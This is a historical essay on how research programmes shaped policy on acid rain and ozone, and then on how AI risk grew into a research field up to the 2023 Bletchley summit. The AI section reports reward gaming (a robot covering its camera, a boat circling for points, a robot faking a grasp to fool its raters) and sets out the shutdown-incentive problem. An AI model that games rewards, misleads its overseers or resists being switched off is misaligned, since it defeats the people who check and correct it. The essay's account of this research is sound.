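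The programme's scientists listed the sources of emissions, measured the acid that fell, and studied its effects on water, soil, forests, crops and buildings. They also built a computer model of how emissions travel and change on the way, which GAO describes as an important part of the effort. Legislators wanted such a model because they could not otherwise tell whether cutting emissions in Ohio would help a particular lake in New York.

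Researchers found that the damage was real but uneven. In the regions most sensitive to acid, 4.2 per cent of lakes were acidic, and acid from the air was the main cause in about three-quarters of those. The share of acidic lakes was much higher in some places, such as the Adirondack mountains of New York. Researchers also found harm to red spruce on high eastern mountains, but no general decline of American forests and no clear loss of crops at ordinary levels of acid rain.

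### Was the programme a reason to wait?

Throughout the 1980s, Reagan administration officials said that the country needed more research before it imposed expensive controls. But in 1983 a National Research Council committee concluded that cutting sulphur emissions across eastern North America would reduce acid fallout roughly in proportion. That same year, a panel appointed by the White House recommended that the government start reducing emissions despite the remaining uncertainty.

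NAPAP was also late. Its first assessment was due in 1985, but GAO's *Management of NAPAP* found in 1987 that it had slipped to June of that year, partly because a new director of research was extensively revising it. The annual reports were late too, and they made no policy recommendations because officials thought the scientific uncertainties were still too great. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the programme's task, which included recommending controls, according to *Acid Rain* by its former director, Kulp.

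When the assessment appeared in September 1987, critics accused Kulp of playing down the damage. The assessment counted a lake as acidic only if its pH was below 5, although some fish and other water animals suffer at a pH below 6. The pH scale is logarithmic, so water at pH 5 is ten times as acidic as water at pH 6. Even with accurate measurements, this threshold could leave out many damaged lakes.

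President George H. W. Bush signed the Clean Air Act amendments on 15 November 1990, before NAPAP published its full integrated assessment in 1991. Congress had seen drafts and heard testimony from the programme's scientists, but the law's required cut in sulphur dioxide of 10 million tons a year was within the range of 8 to 10 million that bills had proposed since the early 1980s. Political changes mattered more. Bush had promised action in his 1988 campaign, and in 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, who wanted controls, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

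Opponents of controls had the opposite complaint. Edward Krug, a soil scientist who had worked on NAPAP, considered acid rain a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, and Reason's *Acid Test* (1992) argued that Congress had ignored the programme's findings. Both complaints can be right. Officials who opposed controls cited the unfinished research as a reason to wait, but once the politics had changed, Congress acted before the research was finished.

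### What the programme contributed

NAPAP's defenders have good evidence that the law used its data. *A New Standard of Performance* (Burtraw and Swift, 1996) explains that the 1990 amendments capped the power industry's total sulphur dioxide emissions and gave each company tradable allowances, each permitting one ton. In the first phase, a plant's basic allocation was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units of heat in the fuel it had burned in an average year from 1985 to 1987. A plant that burned 40 trillion units a year therefore got 50,000 tons (40 million × 2.5 ÷ 2,000). The second phase, from 2000, lowered the rate to 1.2 pounds, which gave the same plant 24,000 tons.

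To make these allocations, the government needed reliable records for hundreds of plants. The law names NAPAP's 1985 emissions inventory as the source for each plant's earlier emission rate, and for its fuel use if other federal records were missing. Congress also kept the programme going and, according to NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress*, asked the scientists to assess the costs, benefits and effectiveness of the new controls. The lake surveys of the 1980s gave them a baseline.

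The controls worked better than their opponents had predicted. A later NAPAP report found that the programme far exceeded its emission-reduction goals at a fraction of the expected cost, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. By 2010 the plants were emitting about 5 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year, below the cap of 8.95 million, though later rules accounted for some of the fall.

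Economists now attribute most of the value of the sulphur dioxide controls to fewer early deaths, because the gas forms fine particles that damage people's hearts and lungs. Most of the argument over the controls had been about other benefits. Krug may have been right about the average lake, but that was a poor reason to reject controls that would also save many lives. NAPAP had listed health among its concerns from the start, but it spent far more effort on lakes and forests, and strong evidence on fine particles came only in the 1990s.

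### Spray cans

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled hairspray and cooled refrigerators. CFCs are harmless to breathe in small amounts and react with almost nothing near the ground. Molina and Rowland argued that they therefore last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

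- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom from a CFC destroys a molecule of ozone, the gas that shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. The second reaction frees the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. One atom can go through this cycle tens of thousands of times before it ends up in a more stable compound, so a small amount of CFC could destroy a lot of ozone.

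Rowland and Molina first told their colleagues in a journal paper, then at a chemistry conference that September called for an end to CFC releases. Campaigners then had an unusually simple request, since anybody could stop buying spray cans. By most accounts, American sales of CFC aerosols fell by more than half before any federal rule took effect. NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* reports that Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest producer of aerosol sprays, announced about a year after the paper that it would give up CFCs, and that Oregon banned CFC aerosols at about the same time. Companies could switch to cheaper propellants such as butane.

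Research ran alongside the campaign. Congress directed NASA to study the upper atmosphere, and CFC manufacturers funded university chemists. In 1975 the World Meteorological Organization called for an intensive international programme (WMO, *Ozone and UV Bulletin*, 2025). In September 1976 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the theory was probably right. It advised waiting for better measurements before regulating, but for no more than two years. Federal agencies published a ban on nearly all CFC aerosols in March 1978, and it took effect that October.

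### The hole and the treaty

The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foam or electronics cleaning. Those uses were growing, and most other countries kept making CFC sprays. Many Americans assumed that the government had solved the problem, much as Downs's attention cycle would predict.

Research did not help the campaigners much at this stage. The National Academy's estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose rose from about 7 per cent in 1976 to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Du Pont, the largest CFC producer, stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. By 1984 world CFC production had passed its level before the aerosol bans.

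In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. None of the models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. NASA's satellite had recorded the low values, but the software had marked them as possible errors and NASA's scientists were still checking them. Farman's group had used a much cheaper instrument, which the British had been running in Antarctica since the 1950s.

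In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate the remaining CFCs. A settlement required the agency to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate them. American producers now faced possible rules that would bind them but not their foreign competitors. In September 1986 an industry group led by Du Pont said it would accept international limits on CFC growth.

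On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments signed it before they knew what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Scientists were flying instruments into the hole from Chile that month, and two weeks after the signing they announced that ozone was low exactly where reactive chlorine was high.

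The treaty required governments to review its controls at least every four years using scientific assessments, so later findings could inform policy. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat says countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

Hundreds of experts prepared the latest assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), for the treaty's members. The executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of this year. The previous assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

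A single year can look much worse than the trend. Unusual winds made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) still expects recovery later this century. It estimates that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. A more lasting concern is that factories leak ozone-depleting chemicals, which the treaty lets them use to make other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these leaks and debris from space could delay recovery by up to a decade.

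### Experts or manufacturers?

The political scientist Peter Haas gives much of the credit for the treaty to what he calls an epistemic community. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the idea, Haas (1992) defines this as a network of recognised experts who share values, a causal view of a problem, standards of evidence and a policy aim. The shared policy aim distinguishes it from an ordinary scientific field. Its members also agree on what causes the problem, unlike a lobby whose members want the same law for different reasons.

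In his case study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas argues that such a community gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both to write their policies. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists its members as including Rowland, Molina, Farman and Paul Crutzen, who later helped to start the debate on nuclear winter. It also lists Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators. This makes the theory harder to test, because if the community includes the officials who made the policy, it influenced the policy by definition.

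Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts corporations at the centre instead. Falkner argues that the ozone problem lent itself to a technological solution, which gave power to the companies that controlled the technology. Governments could hardly ban refrigerants that hospitals and food shops depended on until somebody could supply a replacement, and they relied on producers to tell them how long that would take. Falkner still accepts that there is some truth in the usual account of the protocol, in which governments forced industry to invent something better.

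Du Pont's conduct gives each side some support. It gave up its search for substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have them in about five years if the market justified the expense. Evidently it expected to do well if CFCs were banned, though it did not have a profitable new product ready. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and nine days later Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial prospects had barely changed in those three weeks, so the science probably determined the date. Commercial interest better explains why the company could afford to stop.

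Participants wrote much of the history of the ozone treaty. In *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that their contributors were closely involved in protecting the ozone layer. Participants know what happened in the meetings but may overrate their importance.

### When it makes sense to wait for research

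Officials who order a study may want to know the answer, or they may want to appear active while avoiding expensive measures. Their motives are hard to prove, but one can assess whether the reasons they gave justified waiting.

Suppose equipment to remove a pollutant costs $100 million. If the danger is real, the equipment will prevent $20 million of damage a year for the next 20 years, and if not, it is useless. The odds are even, and a study can settle the question. Ignoring interest, there are three choices:

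- Build now: 0.5 × 400 − 100 = an expected gain of $100 million.
- Study for two years, then build if the danger is real: 0.5 × (360 − 100) = $130 million.
- Study for ten years, then build if the danger is real: 0.5 × (200 − 100) = $50 million.

In this example, a study is better than acting at once if it takes less than five years, because it may save the cost of useless equipment, and worse if it takes longer. The calculation assumes that the government will act on a positive result. If there is only an even chance that it will, a two-year study is worth $65 million, which is less than building now.

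The National Academy committee therefore made sense in 1976 when it proposed a two-year limit for CFCs, and the agencies kept roughly to it. NAPAP had a ten-year timetable, and none of its possible findings would have obliged anyone to cut emissions. Before a study begins, a government can set a deadline and specify which findings would require action. A government that refuses to do either is probably using the research as a substitute for action. The dispute over monitoring a nuclear test ban had the same weakness, since better detection never committed anyone to a treaty.

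Waiting is also easier to defend when action is expensive to undo. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on a scrubber, which removes sulphur from smoke, but a hairspray company that switched from CFCs to butane could have switched back. The damage from CFCs is very hard to undo. CFC-12, one of the main ones, stays in the air for about 100 years on average, so about 61 per cent remains 50 years after release (e^(−50/100) ≈ 0.61). Sulphur dioxide leaves the air within days, so although damaged lakes may take decades to recover, the acid falling on them declines almost as soon as emissions do. Both differences favoured acting sooner on CFCs than on sulphur dioxide.

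### What the two cases can separate

Only a few companies made CFCs in each producing country, and Du Pont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. The acid rain controls covered 110 power plants in their first phase and more than 2,000 generating units in their second, and coal miners feared for their jobs. CFC controls were cheaper to start, required persuading fewer companies, and had a review process that turned findings into decisions. Because the CFC case had all these advantages at once, comparing the two cases cannot show which advantage mattered most.

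Comparing different years within each case is more useful. American policy on CFCs hardly moved between 1978 and 1985, although the same few companies made them and many of the same experts studied them. A small number of producers and a well-connected group of experts were therefore not enough to move policy. Three other things had changed at about the same time: the cheap cuts were over, the public had lost interest, and the new administration disliked regulation.

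Public pressure alone was not enough either. Campaigners, north-eastern states and the Canadian government pressed for acid rain controls throughout the 1980s, while NAPAP was running, and got no law until the leadership in Washington changed. With ozone, most of the public had stopped paying attention by 1980, but a few lawyers kept working on the issue until the discovery of the ozone hole renewed interest in it. The research programmes continued through both the quiet years and the active ones, so their existence cannot explain when governments acted. Neither case shows whether Congress would have acted on acid rain before 1990 without NAPAP, since Reagan's officials might have found another reason to refuse.

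European governments had much the same evidence about acid rain. In 1983 West Germany ordered its large power stations to remove most of the sulphur from their smoke, after newspapers had warned that the country's forests were dying and the Green Party had entered parliament. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent, while the United States and Britain declined to join. The science was evidently uncertain enough for governments to decide either way. The widespread death of German forests never happened, and researchers still disagree about how much the controls helped to prevent it.

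## AI risk becomes a research field, 2000 to 2022

Scientists could measure acid rain and CFCs when people began to warn about them, because both were already in the air, but people who worried about machines more intelligent than humans had nothing to measure. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes such ideas as pure speculation until about 2000. The British astronomer Martin Rees compared the belief in a coming "singularity", when technical progress becomes too fast to understand, to the Christian belief in the Rapture.

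### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer with no university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first he meant to build an extremely intelligent machine because of the good it could do. He later concluded that such a machine would not necessarily care about people, and the institute turned to preventing the harm it might cause. Accounts of when this happened range from about 2003 to 2005.

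The institute tried to interest the public directly, and from 2006 its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, brought its message to thousands of people. But Yudkowsky found that his early appeals mostly attracted people who liked future technology and did not follow his arguments. He began writing about how to reason well instead, in a long series of blog essays and a Harry Potter novel that he published online. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the novel became the most common way for new donors and researchers to discover the institute's work. This evidence is weak because it comes from people who had already done something useful and leaves out readers whom the novel had put off.

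One private introduction may have mattered more than any of the public events. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, the institute's main donor. Thiel became the first investor in their company, DeepMind, which set out to build the kind of machine Yudkowsky was warning about.

### Research before outreach

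The institute counted more peer-reviewed publications for 2012 than for all its earlier years combined, though some came out late (MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*, 2013). It sold the Summit that December and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In April 2013 it announced that it would do much less public outreach and concentrate on mathematics.

MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for cutting outreach. It was unclear that more outreach would achieve much, and a research institute at Oxford had recently stepped up its own while a centre at Cambridge was starting to do the same, both with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". MIRI chose mathematics partly to win over academics. Research on how AI might develop, and what to do about it, draws on several disciplines and rests on assumptions that many academics reject. But a mathematician can quickly understand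 a clearly stated problem, and may enjoy working on it without believing that it matters to the world. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

A problem that MIRI researchers published with an Oxford colleague in 2015 shows what this work was like. Suppose a machine expects to score 10 points by finishing its task, and its designers have to decide how many points it should get if somebody switches it off:

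- If they choose 5, the machine will try to stop anyone from pressing the button.
- If they choose 15, it will try to get somebody to press the button.
- If they choose 10, it has a reason to gamble. Suppose a risky plan has an even chance of scoring 20 or 0. The machine can provoke a shutdown whenever the plan fails, so it expects (20 + 10) ÷ 2 = 15.

Whatever number the designers choose, the machine will not both work normally and let them switch it off. This problem is precise, and researchers can work on it without taking a view on when such machines will exist.

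MIRI was framing its ideas to suit people already in a field, as Frickel and Gross's fourth proposition recommends. It seems to have arrived at this approach independently, because its director, Luke Muehlhauser, did not interview Frickel until July 2014. The interview was part of a series with outside experts, and MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists 16 of these from 2013. Frickel told Muehlhauser that one could treat the theory as a recipe for changing a field, but that as a product it was "still under development". Muehlhauser later studied molecular nanotechnology as a possible warning to people building a field around AI risk.

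MIRI never gave up outreach altogether. In 2013 it sent more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters of Yudkowsky's novel to schools, universities and companies. The larger weakness of its plan was probably its choice of audience. Most people building AI systems were engineers who trained neural networks, and few of them needed theorems about ideal reasoners.

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

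The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of initial funding from James Martin, who had made a fortune writing about computers. The institute gave researchers studying human extinction an affiliation that officials and journalists respected.

The need for academic respectability constrained FHI's research from the start. Sandberg, one of its researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom in its first few years and felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. Much of its early work was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, funded by the European Union. FHI produced 40 journal papers in its first 20 months, some of them mainly to satisfy grants.

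AI became FHI's main subject partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about threats to humanity's survival, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, with Hassabis among the speakers, and hired two technical researchers over the next two years. When AI researchers doubted that AI safety involved any science, FHI's staff started publishing at their conferences.

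In 2012 Rees and two others founded a similar body at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Rees had previously compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

In 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring or raising money, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, and says it once took 308 emails to get a small grant paid into FHI's account. He also admits that FHI neglected university politics and misjudged how its messages would come across. The faculty might give a different account. By the time FHI closed, the field no longer depended on it. As the institute noted in its closing statement, leading AI laboratories and government agencies had taken up its topics.

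### The book, the letter and the grants

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller. It argues that a machine can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. In his best-known example, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips may not help, because the machine can never be certain it has counted correctly and might turn the Earth into equipment for counting them again.

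Burden and colleagues point out that, in this reasoning, the machine always maximises an expected score. People don't obviously behave that way, so intelligence doesn't seem to require it. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, but many machine learning researchers dismissed it. Andrew Ng, one of the most prominent, compared such fears in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new charity that the physicist Max Tegmark had helped to found, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico. So that people could speak frankly, FLI kept journalists out and the participants agreed not to repeat each other's remarks without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). This meeting did more than any other to make the subject respectable, and it depended on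 people who were already convinced of the risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, names the funders as FLI and Jaan Tallinn, another of CSER's founders.

An open letter followed, calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 early signatories among AI scientists and safety researchers, including the president of the main AI society, DeepMind's three founders, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Yudkowsky and Rees also signed. Pauling's petition had asked governments to stop testing bombs, but this letter asked for more research, which was already many signatories' job, and people could sign it without believing that AI might kill everybody.

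Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for a research programme. Few machine learning researchers had taken AI risk seriously before then. FLI's *AI grant results* (2015) reports that about 300 teams applied within a few months, asking for about $100 million in total. In July FLI chose 37 of them to share about $7 million, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy.

### How reward gaming became a testable problem

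Applicants still needed experiments to run. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described five ways a machine learning system might cause an accident and suggested experiments on each. They said the discussion didn't need extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make it needlessly speculative.

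"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used a cleaning robot as its running example. Suppose a room contains ten spills, all in view of the robot's camera, and every minute the robot earns one point for each spill the camera cannot see. A robot that cleans up one spill a minute earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points in the first 10 minutes and 100 in the next 10, for a total of 155. A robot that covers its camera at once earns 10 points every minute, or 200 over the same 20 minutes, so training the robot to earn points trains it to cover its camera.

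The robot example is a small version of Bostrom's paperclip problem. In both, the machine does what its instructions reward rather than what its makers wanted. But a researcher can build the robot and compare its score with the number of spills it has actually removed.

In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

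In November 2017 DeepMind researchers published a set of simple test worlds for learning programs. In each world the program learned from a score it could see, while a hidden score measured how well it did what the designers wanted. In one world the program had to water tomatoes, but it could also step onto a square that made all the tomatoes look watered. Two standard learning methods earned high visible scores but poor hidden ones. Graduate students could now try to invent a method that did better, and reviewers could check whether it worked.

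These tests covered only part of the worry. The researchers always knew the hidden score because they had written it, whereas Bostrom feared a machine clever enough to mislead the people checking it. A small case of this occurred in 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by having people choose the better of two video clips. One robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

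### Laboratories and large donors

Russell opened a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley in 2016, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a partnership between universities including Cambridge and Oxford, started the same year. But companies had most of the computing power and the best models. Musk, Thiel and others had announced OpenAI in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, though it received only a fraction of that in donations. Its stated aim, like DeepMind's, was to build AI that outperformed people at most work and make sure it benefited everyone.

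According to Campos and Schiff, influence began to move away from MIRI in 2015 and 2016. The newcomers thought AI would improve gradually and the technical problems were less hopeless than MIRI believed, so they could learn from experiments on existing systems. Amodei and Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. Both had left by early 2021, Amodei to start Anthropic, a rival company, and Christiano to start a research charity.

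Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that also paid for Muehlhauser's later case studies, became the largest donor. It is now called Coefficient Giving, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives the most recent total for its grants. The last two rows of the table cover its grants to the whole field, so the first of those rows includes the two grants to FHI.

| Period | Money for AI risk and related research | Amount |
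|---|---|---|
| 2005–2016 | FHI's main backers, for all its subjects | about £4.2 million |
| 2015 | FLI's grants to 37 teams | about $7 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy to FHI | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy to FHI | £13.3 million |
| Up to 2023 | Open Philanthropy, whole field | $330 million |
| January 2024 to late 2025 | Coefficient Giving, whole field | over $205 million |

The 2018 grant was about three times what FHI's main backers had given it in its first eleven years, though the faculty's restrictions left much of it unspent. Open Philanthropy's giving to the field averaged roughly $40 million a year up to 2023 and has since risen to about $100 million.

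The number of people working in the field also grew. FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. A rough tally of organisations working on AI safety found about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, when about 600 were in technical research. The tally leaves out many people in universities and companies who do similar work under another name, and includes some whose work is only partly about AI safety. The technical workforce grew by about 21 per cent a year from 2010 to 2025, doubling roughly every three and a half years, with most of the increase after 2020.

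Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is still controversial. Critics say it helped speed up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave a safety-minded donor some influence there. Nobody can check what would have happened without the grant. Campos and Schiff think the whole field has this difficulty, because donors who want to prevent a catastrophe have no measure of success comparable to a wildlife donor's count of animals.

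### Why machine learning researchers joined

Arguments about AI risk help to explain who started the field, and they persuaded several of the donors who paid for it. People in the field often credit these arguments for its later growth too, but they cannot explain that growth alone. Bostrom had published the paperclip example by 2003 and the full case in 2014, yet the number of people working on the problem grew slowly until 2020.

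Prestige probably helped in 2015, because a doctoral student who wanted to work on AI safety could now point to Russell's signature. But the most famous researchers in deep learning, the method behind nearly all the recent progress, were not much worried at the time. Transformer quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe".

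Researchers quickly proposed $100 million worth of projects in response to FLI's call, which suggests that money also mattered. Some of them were probably already doing the work and described it in new terms. Grants generally increase the amount of research on a topic, but they cannot make other researchers respect that topic.

The best explanation for the timing is that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want, had become a way to make a better product. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, which predicts text one piece at a time. It was clearly capable, but getting it to follow an instruction took skill. OpenAI's researchers adapted the 2017 method, in which people compare two results and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In early 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original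 GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Surveys of researchers fit this explanation. In 2016 and 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The share who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more rose from 49 to 69 per cent, but the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent both times. Many had evidently come to value the research without becoming more afraid. Most invitees did not reply, so the figures are only a rough guide. Better models may also have made the old arguments more convincing to some people, and funding was rising in the same years, so the timing is not enough to isolate one cause.

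### The culture of the field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety field in the spring of 2022. They listed the research, fellowships and institutions that its donors funded, then analysed what the money had produced. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes four connected activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, technical research, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's book, join a forum, get career advice there and end up working on AI at a company, with the same small community shaping each step.

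Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, reports that some competitions offered up to $1 million in prizes, and that organisers increasingly made them part of academic computer science conferences to bring the subject into the mainstream. Most of the donors came from effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources. Many newcomers had no attachment to the movement but still had to pass through institutions it had shaped. Ahmed fears that one way of thinking will crowd out the others.

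The study describes those institutions well, but its method was biased towards finding a close-knit community because it started with what a close-knit group of donors had funded. It could easily have missed researchers who worked on unreliable AI systems with ordinary university money. Ahmed also writes that the field focuses on dangers hundreds of years away, but many of its members expected them within decades or sooner.

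Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving largely funds, makes a related complaint about how the field checks its work. Many researchers post their results on LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, or on a more selective offshoot. Joining the offshoot requires earning the trust of existing members, and being a professional alignment researcher is not enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

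This has had drawbacks. Computational linguists complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, keep reinventing existing methods. Other critics compare research on whether AI systems scheme against their users to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into the apes' signs.

AI risk researchers defend posting work before peer review mainly on the grounds that review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs a safety research organisation, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also unreliable, and overworked reviewers have been passing papers to ChatGPT. Mainstream machine learning researchers also post their work before review, for the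 same reasons.

These replies justify publishing early, but not showing the work only to friends. A researcher can post a paper immediately and also submit it to a conference, as FHI's staff learned to do when AI researchers doubted them. FHI's early years also partly support the insiders, since universities made its researchers spend time on papers they thought unimportant. The insiders were insular partly because they had been shut out, much as boundary work had shut out the phrenologists and the cryonicists.

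### Safety engineering and ethics

Engineers had been preventing accidents in aircraft and chemical plants for decades before AI risk became a research field, and computer scientists and social scientists had been studying unfair decisions by algorithms. Some researchers in these areas thought the new field had taken the word "safety" and applied it to speculative disasters. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe made a careful version of this criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They looked at real incidents and found that the five problems from the 2016 paper described some of what had gone wrong. Explaining the rest required looking at the people and organisations around the system, as safety engineers generally do. Ahmed worries that well-documented harms, such as discrimination in hiring, will come to seem less urgent.

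Replying to both camps, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that definition, work on bias and privacy belongs to the field as much as work on extinction does, and funders should judge each project on its merits. They also think it is a mistake to treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Their approach would be a sensible way to run a field, but the donors of the 2010s did not spend their money this way.

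The charge that catastrophic risk drew attention and money away from present harms is hard to support for the years before 2022. Campos and Schiff report that AI ethics had unusual success with governments, whose AI strategy documents very often had long sections on it. Most of Open Philanthropy's money would probably never have gone to research on biased hiring. In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not reduce people's concern about present harms. There is better evidence that the two groups work separately. A mapping of more than 6,000 papers found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work with their own side and that the few links between them are fragile, so each side has less chance to learn from the other's mistakes.

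### What the field stopped asking

MIRI chose mathematical problems in 2013 partly because mathematicians would work on them, and set aside philosophical problems that nobody yet knew how to state clearly. *Concrete Problems* then left out superintelligence and kept the problems that a student could test on a simulated robot. After 2020 the companies mostly paid for research that made language models more useful. Each step narrowed the field but brought in researchers, and some of what they learned about reward gaming would apply to more powerful systems. The narrowing was milder than in nanotechnology, where research on particles gave no information about assemblers.

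The question of whose wishes a machine should follow narrowed the most. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. He left open how much agreement this would require, and nobody knew how to calculate what people would want. In 2022 OpenAI trained its improved model on the preferences of about 40 contractors, who followed its researchers' instructions. The method worked for this much narrower question, but the researchers acknowledged that the group did not represent everyone the model would affect.

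The field also produced little work on whether anyone should build such machines. Companies had good reason to fund research that made their models follow instructions, but almost none to fund research on whether to stop building them. MIRI, which had largely left public outreach to the universities in 2013, eventually resumed it to raise that question.

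## AI risk enters government and returns to public campaigning, 2023 to 2026

In 2022 AI risk was still mostly a concern of donors, companies and a few institutes. Governments took it up in 2023, and by the end of 2026 the British prime minister was calling it the main task of Britain's G20 presidency. Meanwhile MIRI went back to persuading the public, and small groups of protesters began to gather outside AI companies.

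### The letters and the summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. About a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning.

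Unlike the March letter, which asked companies to do something expensive, the May statement made no specific request, so it was easy to sign. It also gave officials a list of names they could cite. In June Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit. It took place at Bletchley Park that November, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes at about the same time.

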